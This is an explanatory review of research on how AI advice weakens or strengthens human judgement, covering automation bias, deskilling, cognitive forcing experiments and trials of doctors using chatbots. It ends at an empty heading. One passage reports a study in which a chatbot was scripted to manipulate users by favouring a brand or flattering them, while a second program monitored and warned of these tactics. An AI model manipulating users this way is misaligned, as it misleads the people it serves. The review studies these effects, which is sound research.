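# Making AI a less dangerous tool: how design and organisation strengthen or weaken human judgement

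## How AI advice can improve or weaken a person's judgement

Decision support is AI that advises a person but leaves the decision to them. A doctor reads a list of possible diagnoses that software has drawn up from a patient's notes. A social worker sees a risk score next to a family's file, and a programmer reviews code that an AI assistant has written. Each of them can accept, change or reject the output. Many newer systems run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text, such as the model behind a chatbot. Older ones mostly produce a label, a number or an alarm.

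Judgement here means a person's ability to reach, check and defend a decision, including when the AI is wrong or absent. AI advice can improve it by supplying a missing fact or exposing a mistake. It can also let the person skip the thinking, in which case their agreement provides no check on the AI's answer. Psychologists and engineers encountered this problem in aircraft cockpits and process-plant control rooms decades before chatbots, and some of the vocabulary comes from those settings.

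### How an adviser becomes the decider

An AI system replaces the person making a decision when its output takes effect without review, as when a spam filter deletes a message that nobody looks at. A system that advises has an effect only through somebody's choice. Whether a system replaces or advises depends on how people use its output, not on how it was marketed. If a clerk approves 400 recommendations a day without opening the files, the AI is making the decisions.

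Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, attribute this weakening of judgement to the order in which the person and the AI work. The person usually decides after seeing the AI's advice, so the result depends on whether they can tell good advice from bad, which people do poorly. Someone who is short of time and knows that the AI does better on average may simply default to its suggestion. Their skill may then fade from lack of use, leaving them less able to make the final decision that the arrangement was meant to reserve for them.

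Carelessness need not come into it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the task alone, at some cost in effort. Let a right decision be worth 1, a wrong one cost β, and the effort of solving cost λ. A rational person who is right with probability h when working alone will accept the advice whenever the AI's confidence in it is at least

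h − λ/(1 + β)

A person who is right 75% of the time, with a penalty for mistakes of β = 1, would accept only advice with a confidence of 75% or more if thinking took no effort. If a long queue raises the effort to 0.3, the threshold drops to 60%, and the person accepts some advice that is less reliable than their own work. At the same effort, raising the penalty to 9 brings the threshold back up to 72%. The model generously assumes that the AI's confidence figures are accurate. Still, it implies that employers have much of the control over when staff accept advice, because they decide how long a case may take and what consequences an error has for the person who signs. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, add that an organisation which treats an AI system as authoritative signals to its staff that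 checking is unnecessary.

### The basic terms

The examples in the table all concern an invented pharmacist who checks prescriptions with the help of an AI.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Accepting AI output that the person should have rejected | The pharmacist approves a tenfold overdose that the AI has passed as safe. |
| Underreliance | Rejecting or ignoring AI output that the person should have accepted | The pharmacist dismisses a correct warning that two drugs interact. |
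| Appropriate reliance | Accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | The pharmacist acts on the interaction warning and stops the overdose. |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs | The pharmacist would query an odd dose from a colleague but waves it through from the computer. |
| Complementarity | A person and an AI together doing better than either does alone | The pharmacist alone catches 80 errors in 100, the AI alone 85, and the two together 95. |
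| Cognitive offloading | Handing part of one's thinking to an external aid | The pharmacist reads children's doses off the screen instead of working them out. |
| Deskilling | Loss of a skill, or failure to acquire it, because the AI does the work that would exercise it | When the system goes down two years later, the pharmacist can no longer work out a child's dose. |

Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A nurse may distrust a tool and follow it anyway to save time. Agreeing with an AI does not prove reliance either, because the person might have given the same answer without it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the experimenters could see who changed their answer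 and in which direction. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowdworkers, so the results may not apply to professionals working in their own field.

The two reviewers also found that researchers pay more attention to overreliance than to underreliance, even though underreliance can be the larger problem. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. When the AI's answer differed from a person's and was right, people switched to it only 34% of the time. When it differed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Because the AI was right more often than not, this reluctance to switch made people's decisions less accurate.

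### Bainbridge's ironies, and misuse and disuse

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation can weaken the people who supervise it. It discusses process plants, with examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards the operator as slow and unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with what the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

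Automation makes both jobs harder. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, because by then the process is already behaving abnormally. Yet physical skills decay without use, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. An experienced operator may therefore have lost these skills after years of monitoring. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

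Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Laboratory work on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. And if managers have installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of those decisions to accept. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". The most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that seems unreasonable, practice on a simulator.

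Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it concerns operators who must act within seconds or minutes. Bainbridge grants that people without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers", so a lawyer with a week to check a draft is better placed than a pilot. The point about practice still applies when there is more time, and Bainbridge applies it to advice as well as to control. An operator who follows a computer's instructions gets no practice in working things out.

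Fourteen years later, Parasuraman and Riley classified how people deal with automation. Use is voluntarily switching an automated system on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Disuse is neglecting a system that would have helped, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers.

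False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches every fault and raises a false alarm in only 1% of normal readings. If one reading in a thousand is a real fault, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and operators will learn to ignore them. Designers produce this result unintentionally when they set the sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Parasuraman and Riley use a fourth term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without properly considering its effect on human performance. Abuse leads to both misuse and disuse, so blaming the operator for either may overlook an earlier mistake by designers or managers.

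### A formula for team accuracy

A little algebra shows when a person adds something to an AI. Suppose that the AI is right in a share p of cases. The person accepts a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice. After rejecting advice the person works the case out alone, perhaps arriving at the AI's answer after all, and is right with probability h. The accuracy of the team, T, is then

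T = p[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − p)(1 − b)h

The first part covers cases in which the AI was right: the person either accepts, or rejects and finds the answer anyway. The second covers cases in which it was wrong, where the team succeeds only if the person rejects the advice and then does better. With invented values of p = 0.90 and h = 0.75, different habits give these results:

| What the person does | a | b | T |
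|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Accepts most advice, right or wrong | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.899 |
| Accepts most right advice, rejects most wrong advice | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.941 |
| Tells right from wrong perfectly | 1 | 0 | 0.975 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0.750 |

The reviewer in the second row seems conscientious, occasionally overruling the AI, but does not improve overall accuracy. In 1,000 cases, this reviewer rejects 20 of the AI's 100 errors and corrects 15 of them, but also rejects 63 correct answers and makes about 16 of them wrong. The reviewer in the third row corrects about 52 errors and makes about 11 correct answers wrong. Both reviewers accept most of the AI's advice. Nearly all of the four-point difference in accuracy comes from b, the share of wrong advice that the reviewer accepts.

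The formula assumes that h is the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat the person as "uniformly accurate". This probably overestimates the person's accuracy when the AI is wrong, because cases that mislead a machine often mislead people too. Berger and colleagues looked at cases in which one person, working unaided, had disagreed with the AI, and checked how often a second unaided person was right. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. Replacing 0.75 in the third row with those two values lowers T from 0.94 to 0.92, which halves the team's advantage over the AI alone. The formula also requires answers that are clearly right or wrong and that people accept or reject whole, whereas a page of LLM text can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next.

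Experiments suggest that complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, is hard to achieve. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 studies and found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved on the better partner's results when that partner was the person, but worsened them when it was the AI. For generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers and found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.35. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, with only small human audits, so individual figures may change.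 The pattern matches the earlier one, though the two analyses share almost no studies. The formula offers one reason. At p = 0.90, nine answers are right for every wrong one, so there are far more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

### A worse decision today, a less able person later

AI advice can lead a person to make a worse decision, and it can leave them less skilled in the long run. Either harm can occur without the other. A trainee who copies the AI's correct answers makes good decisions but learns little, and an expert whom the AI misleads once may lose no skill.

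A study that measures only the team's accuracy can easily miss the second harm. Suppose the reviewer in the third row loses practice and h falls from 0.75 to 0.60, while a and b stay the same. The team's accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.92, a drop that a modest trial might not detect. The reviewer's accuracy when working alone has fallen by 15 percentage points, but nobody finds out until the AI is unavailable. Conversely, a test of only unaided skill can record a decline but miss the better decisions people made with the tool. Researchers have mostly measured immediate performance. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of reliance rarely measure deskilling, and Vaccaro and colleagues state that their estimates do not settle what happens to learning or skill retention.

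How much skill people lose by offloading mental work to tools is still in dispute. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Offloading generally improves performance on the task at hand but reduces people's unaided memory and skill for the material they hand over. For instance, habitual users of satellite navigation showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. However, meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Generative AI might differ because a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the person to frame the problem, whereas an LLM can also compose the argument. The paper treats this as a hypothesis with early and limited support, which seems right.

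### Four kinds of choice

The people who build, buy and manage AI systems can influence both harms without changing the underlying model. They can change the interface, including what appears on the screen, when it appears, and whether accepting the AI's advice takes less effort than checking it. They can also change the workflow, meaning who judges first and who sees which cases. Berger and colleagues tested a workflow on their ten datasets in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. This beat the usual arrangement in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but required a second person's opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues calculated the result by recombining judgements that people had already made, so it shows what the arrangement could do, but the arrangement has not yet been tested in a working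 clinic.

The third kind of choice is user training, which includes teaching people where a system tends to fail and, as Bainbridge urged, having them regularly practise the task without it. The fourth is the organisation's rules and incentives: how many cases a person must clear in a day, whether they must justify overruling the AI in writing, and who is held responsible for a mistake. These determine how much checking a sensible employee will do, so a warning on the screen will not do much for someone with two minutes per file.

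## Laboratory experiments on making people think before they accept an answer

A human-AI team's accuracy depends heavily on how much wrong advice the person accepts, so one way to improve it is to make people think before they accept any advice. Laboratories are a good place to test this because the experimenter decides when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with 1,372 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

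The participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles all have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

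The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. About a third had no chatbot, and they solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The rest solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include the puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot, which was nearly half the time. When they did consult it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They behaved almost exactly like the reviewer in the second row of the earlier accuracy table, who occasionally overrules the AI without improving on it.

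Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. Their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, a larger increase than in their accuracy, and was not significantly lower among those who had received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

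In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. But these people had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

### What "cognitive surrender" means

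Shaw and Nave observed a behaviour they call cognitive surrender, in which a person stops deliberating and adopts the AI's answer as their own without evaluating it. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which they define more narrowly than usual. In their sense, a person who offloads hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when someone using a calculator notices that the total looks too high.

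Surrender is hard to distinguish from offloading in the data. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73% of the time, rejected it and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the first outcome as surrender and the second as offloading. But people who read the chatbot's rationale carefully and found it convincing would also be counted as surrendering. So would people who had already settled on the tempting wrong answer themselves, since the chatbot's wrong answer was always that one. People working alone missed more than half the puzzles, so many had probably done this. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 31% is better evidence of harm than the 73%, because it compares people with and without the chatbot.

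Shaw and Nave also propose a theory that adds AI as a System 3 to the two systems into which psychologists often divide thinking, a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. The experimental results do not depend on this theory. A simpler account, in which people save effort by trusting a source that sounds competent, would predict much the same behaviour.

Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Deferring to a system may be the best policy when it is statistically better than the person, as it may be at assessing risks from large amounts of data. They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. This matters for the design of remedies, because an interface that makes people resist all advice will also make them reject good advice.

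### Pay and feedback

The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether a reason to be careful would help. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. A second group got neither the money nor the feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, money and feedback together raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%. They also raised the acceptance of right advice from 88% to 92%, so these people were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

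The improvement looks smaller when compared with how people did without the chatbot. Everyone in this experiment solved one puzzle alone, and pay and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42% to 64%. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. Although people worked harder with the incentives, wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 without the incentives.

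The team-accuracy formula gives a rough estimate for a better AI. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, people accept right and wrong advice at the rates seen in this experiment, and h is each group's accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot. The team would then be right 84% of the time without the incentives and 90% with them, so even the more careful group would only match the AI working alone.

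Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback only together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The feedback may have mattered a lot, because it let people discover within a few puzzles that the chatbot was unreliable. Few workplaces can offer anything similar. A doctor may not learn for weeks that a diagnosis was wrong, or may never learn it, and an employer can't easily pay a bonus for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

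### Four ways to interrupt a quick acceptance

Interface designers usually don't control pay or feedback, but they can add a step that makes people think before they can accept AI advice, a technique called cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and ruling out an alternative diagnosis are used to interrupt hasty conclusions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* and tested three versions.

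The 199 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In the rest, it suggested replacing the ingredient with the second-highest carbohydrate content. In the ordinary version, people saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation that listed the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

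In one forcing design, people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then revise it. This protects them from anchoring on the AI's answer, and they have a reason to read its explanation when it disagrees with them. But every case takes as much effort as it would without the AI. A trial with doctors, described in the next section, also tested whether the person or the AI should answer first.

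A second design made people wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own hypothesis during the wait and then check it against the explanation. But the design did not require this, and someone who spent the wait thinking about something else would be no better prepared.

In the lightest design, people had to press a button to get the advice, on the theory that they would pay more attention to something they had requested. Shaw and Nave's later puzzle experiments give some reason to doubt this. Their chatbot was also optional, but people who chose to consult it in the laboratory followed its wrong answers four times out of five.

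A fourth possibility is to make people state why the advice might be wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) credit this design to Buçinca and colleagues, but they report no such condition in their 2021 experiment. The design most resembles the medical practice of ruling out an alternative. Unlike the other three, it directs people's attention to possible faults in the AI's answer, whereas a delay or a button leaves them to decide what to think about.

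The 2021 results for finding the right ingredient were as follows.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Photographs the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think before accepting its answer more than tripled their accuracy and reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI did much better on those photographs, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show whether answering first is better than waiting.

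Forcing also did not improve accuracy overall. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient roughly 72% of the time with an ordinary explanation and 67% with forcing. This small loss on many good suggestions cancelled the larger gain on a few bad ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, likewise read the experiment as showing that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice as well as incorrect advice. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It might be worthwhile in a clinic where a missed overdose does far more harm than a needless query, but not where both errors are equally harmful.

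The experiment did not achieve complementarity either, since 57% is well below the simulated AI's 75%. It succeeded only against the easier standard of people working alone. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that such losses were typical of decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more promise. Adding explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference.

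Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the interfaces they trusted and liked least. This was a correlation across people and designs. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but the lower scores these designs received for trust and preference could have arisen by chance. A company that chooses an interface by asking users which one they like could still pick the worse one.

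The benefit also varied with need for cognition, a psychological measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both high and low scorers find the right ingredient. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, it significantly helped only the high scorers, raising their success from 2% to 11%. They were also the group that liked forcing less than the ordinary version.

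*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the more basic objection that these designs still explain only the machine's choice. It argues for support organised around the hypotheses a person is weighing. A doctor torn between two diagnoses learns little from a detailed case for a third, even if the software makes them wait before showing it.

### When an explanation helps

In the meal experiment, people who had an explanation and no forcing found the right ingredient in only 8% of the photographs that the AI got wrong, even though explanations were supposed to let people see when the AI's reasoning had gone wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom evaluate each explanation, because that takes effort. Instead, they suggest, people form a general impression of the AI's competence, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression.

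Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In their five studies, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. For example, a line drawn from the entrance of a maze to the exit is easy to check, but a paragraph describing every turn may take as long to check as the maze takes to solve.

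The model that Bansal and colleagues used for accepting advice can be extended to show why cheap checking matters so much. The symbols β (the cost of a wrong decision), λ (the effort of solving the task) and h (the person's accuracy alone) keep their meanings. Let the advice be wrong with probability q, and suppose that checking it costs v and always exposes an error, after which the person solves the task. Compared with accepting the advice unread, checking is worthwhile only if

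v < q[h(1 + β) − λ]

With h = 0.75, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, and an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is below 0.12, or 40% of the effort of solving the task. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the limit falls to 0.024, or 8% of that effort. An explanation that was worth reading may therefore stop being worth reading as the AI improves, even though each remaining error is as harmful as before. A larger penalty for mistakes raises the limit.

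This suggests judging an explanation by how quickly it lets someone find a mistake. A link to the exact line in a patient's record lets the reader check an answer quickly. Several fluent paragraphs of reasoning take longer to check and may make the system look more competent than it is.

Two other experiments that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite fit this account fairly well. De Jong and colleagues (2025) showed people only part of the AI's solution, hoping they would work out the rest. People relied less on wrong answers than they did with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced this reliance further, perhaps because it is easier to check. Danry and colleagues (2023) had an AI phrase its assessment of an argument as a question. People judged the logic better this way than when the AI explained its assessment or gave no feedback.

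### Experiments in which forcing did not help

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI recommendation, with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the designs reduced the influence of biased recommendations, and they failed most clearly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that bias shows up across many cases, so careful thought about a single patient may not reveal that the system rates similar patients differently. Careful thought also will not help someone who shares the bias.

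LLMs present a different difficulty, because they produce long documents that a person cannot simply accept or reject. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a meeting. For each task, an AI had produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, which showed whether they had noticed the errors.

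Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but their evidence is weak. People who answered it overlooked errors less often than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked neither question. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. Doing both exercises brought no clear gain either. The experiment gives designers little reason to add either question to a writing tool.

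People's impressions can also be a poor guide to results. In separate interviews, none of the 12 people said that having no question supported critical thinking, and several said the questions had led them to reread the plan or the source material. Rereading may be useful, but in the larger experiment it did not reliably lead people to notice more errors.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a plain warning with forcing, in which people also had to write a response to the warning. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the experimenters had scripted to steer them, for instance by favouring a brand or flattering them. A second program monitored the conversation and, in some versions, displayed a warning when it detected such a tactic. Without intervention, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Plain warnings at the moment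 of detection lowered this to 53.7%. With forcing, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the others.

The extra work therefore brought no detectable benefit, although with only 30 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest one. The plain warnings changed what people chose without making them noticeably better at pointing out manipulation. Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. A short, well-timed interruption may make a recommendation less influential even if the person doesn't work out what is wrong with it.

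Even a notice shown before the task can change how much people rely on an AI. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short essays with an AI that suggested text. Some first saw a chart that presented the AI as having particular values on matters such as religion and trust. On average, seeing the chart reduced the AI-written share of the essays by 20%. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on those values, so people seem to have reacted more to the idea that the AI held views than to any bias in its text. Because personal essays have no right answer, the study doesn't show whether the reduced reliance was more appropriate.

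### From paid participants to professionals

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. The puzzle solvers had the same chatbot and differed only in time limits or incentives, so those conditions must have caused the differences in how they treated its advice. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible in real workplaces. For example, a hospital that introduces an AI system usually changes staffing, training and caseload as well.

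The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, and the simulated AI in the meal experiment was wrong a quarter of the time. Good systems make fewer errors, so their users have less reason to check and less practice at catching mistakes. The experimenters also chose errors that suited the experiment. A wrong answer that matches most people's first intuition is unusually hard to reject, whereas an experienced professional might spot many real errors at a glance. The first difference may make errors harder to catch at work than in the laboratory, and the second may make them easier to catch. The laboratory results cannot show which matters more in a given job.

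The participants also had far less reason to care about the answer than a nurse or a judge does. Buçinca and colleagues paid them $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, with a small bonus for the top performers, and excluded 49 of the 260 recruits for choosing ingredients that were not on the plate in more than 55% of the questions. The researchers nevertheless expect their results to generalise, because experts making serious decisions also use mental shortcuts and make predictable errors. That is a fair reason to expect overreliance among professionals, but it does not show that a 30-second delay would correct it.

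These experiments were also too short to show whether people get used to a forcing step and start clicking through it, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people do with repeated security warnings. Nor did the experiments test whether forcing preserves skill. There is a hint that it might, since people in a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina retained knowledge from AI advice only when they had actively considered it. The evidence on pupils and programmers, including the effect of giving learners feedback on how they use AI, comes closer to answering that question.

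The time that forcing takes is a further obstacle. A 30-second wait is a minor nuisance in an experiment with two dozen questions, but it would add three hours and twenty minutes to the day of a clerk who approves 400 recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. A system would have to predict which cases those are, taking into account its own uncertainty and how the particular user tends to respond.

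## Doctors diagnosing with a chatbot: training, warnings and who answers first

Trials with doctors should show whether professional skill protects people from overreliance. In an early trial, doctors who could use a strong chatbot gained little from it, which pointed to a problem other than overreliance.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which are written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half of the doctors could use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources.

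For each vignette, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the chatbot. A score of 76% therefore means 76% of the available points, not 76% of patients diagnosed correctly. The later trials in Pakistan and the United States used similar marking schemes.

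The doctors' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well) from −4 to 8. The trial did not detect a benefit, though a modest one was possible. Goh and colleagues also gave the vignettes directly to GPT-4, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%. The adjusted gap between GPT-4 and the doctors working without the chatbot was 16 points. The interval was wide, from 2 to 30, because GPT-4 had answered the six cases only three times.

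The doctors may have got poor answers because they asked the chatbot poor questions, or they may have set good answers aside. Goh and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation, since an LLM's output depends heavily on the wording of the request. They suggested training doctors to write better prompts or building tested prompts into hospital software. Every doctor whose transcript survived had used the chatbot, so simple neglect can't be the reason. Doctors who already used LLMs more than once a month seemed to gain more from it, but the groups were too small to be sure.

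Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, so its 92% is out of date as a measure of AI. But the gap between what the model could do and what doctors did with it is still relevant. Researchers have since tried to close it by changing what doctors know, what the screen shows and who answers first.

### Training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran three trials with doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* covers the first, which ended in May 2025. Sixty doctors took part and 58 finished. After the course, they had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes, and only half could consult an LLM.

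The doctors with the LLM averaged 71.4%, against 42.6% for the others. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, with an interval from 22.8 to 32.2. The two groups spent about the same time on each case. The effect is much larger than the 2 points that Goh and colleagues found, and the training is one possible explanation.

The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because every doctor had it and chance decided only who could use the LLM. The 27.5 points therefore measure how much trained doctors gain from access to an LLM. The doctors without AI also scored much lower than their American counterparts, 43% against 74%, so the LLM had far more room to improve scores. Measuring the effect of a course would require giving every doctor the LLM and choosing at random who takes the course first, which none of the three trials did.

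Even after the course, doctors who could consult the LLM scored 11.5 points lower than the LLM working alone.

### What happened when the advice was wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the second trial, which Qazi and colleagues ran between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors took a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then diagnosed six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, as in the first trial. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors in three of the six.

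The doctors did not have to read the recommendations and could also use conventional resources. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

The doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with the flawed set 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages include the three vignettes on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, then by the unadjusted figures the doctors with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time in the three vignettes with errors. So they often resisted or ignored a wrong recommendation, but the errors still made their diagnoses considerably less accurate.

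Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that any false information would lower doctors' scores. A misleading referral letter or a senior colleague's mistaken hunch would presumably have the same effect. If so, the drop is not evidence that doctors are especially prone to trusting machines, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

The trial's design leaves this objection standing. Testing it would take a further group of doctors who received the same wrong diagnoses from a human source, and the trial had no such group. It did not have a group without AI either, which causes a second difficulty. Write R for the score with right advice, W for the score with wrong advice and N for the score with none. The measured gap is then

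R − W = (R − N) + (N − W)

The first bracket is the help from correct advice, and the second is the harm from wrong advice. The trial measured only their sum, so some of the 14 points may be help that the second group missed in three vignettes rather than harm from the errors.

Doctors without an LLM averaged 43% in the 2025 trial, which gives a hint about N. Doctors in this trial scored 73% with flawed advice in half the cases. The two trials used different doctors, and perhaps cases of different difficulty, so the difference between these scores isn't a reliable measure of the chatbot's effect. But the comparison is a good reason not to read the 14 points as the loss from using a fallible chatbot instead of none.

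The objection weakens the practical finding less. A hospital that relies on a training course as its safeguard needs to know whether trained doctors filter out wrong advice. These doctors did so only partly, despite 20 hours of teaching, other sources to check against and the freedom to ignore the chatbot. Whether they would have believed a colleague's wrong advice as readily makes little difference to the patient. However, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

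### A traffic light for each recommendation

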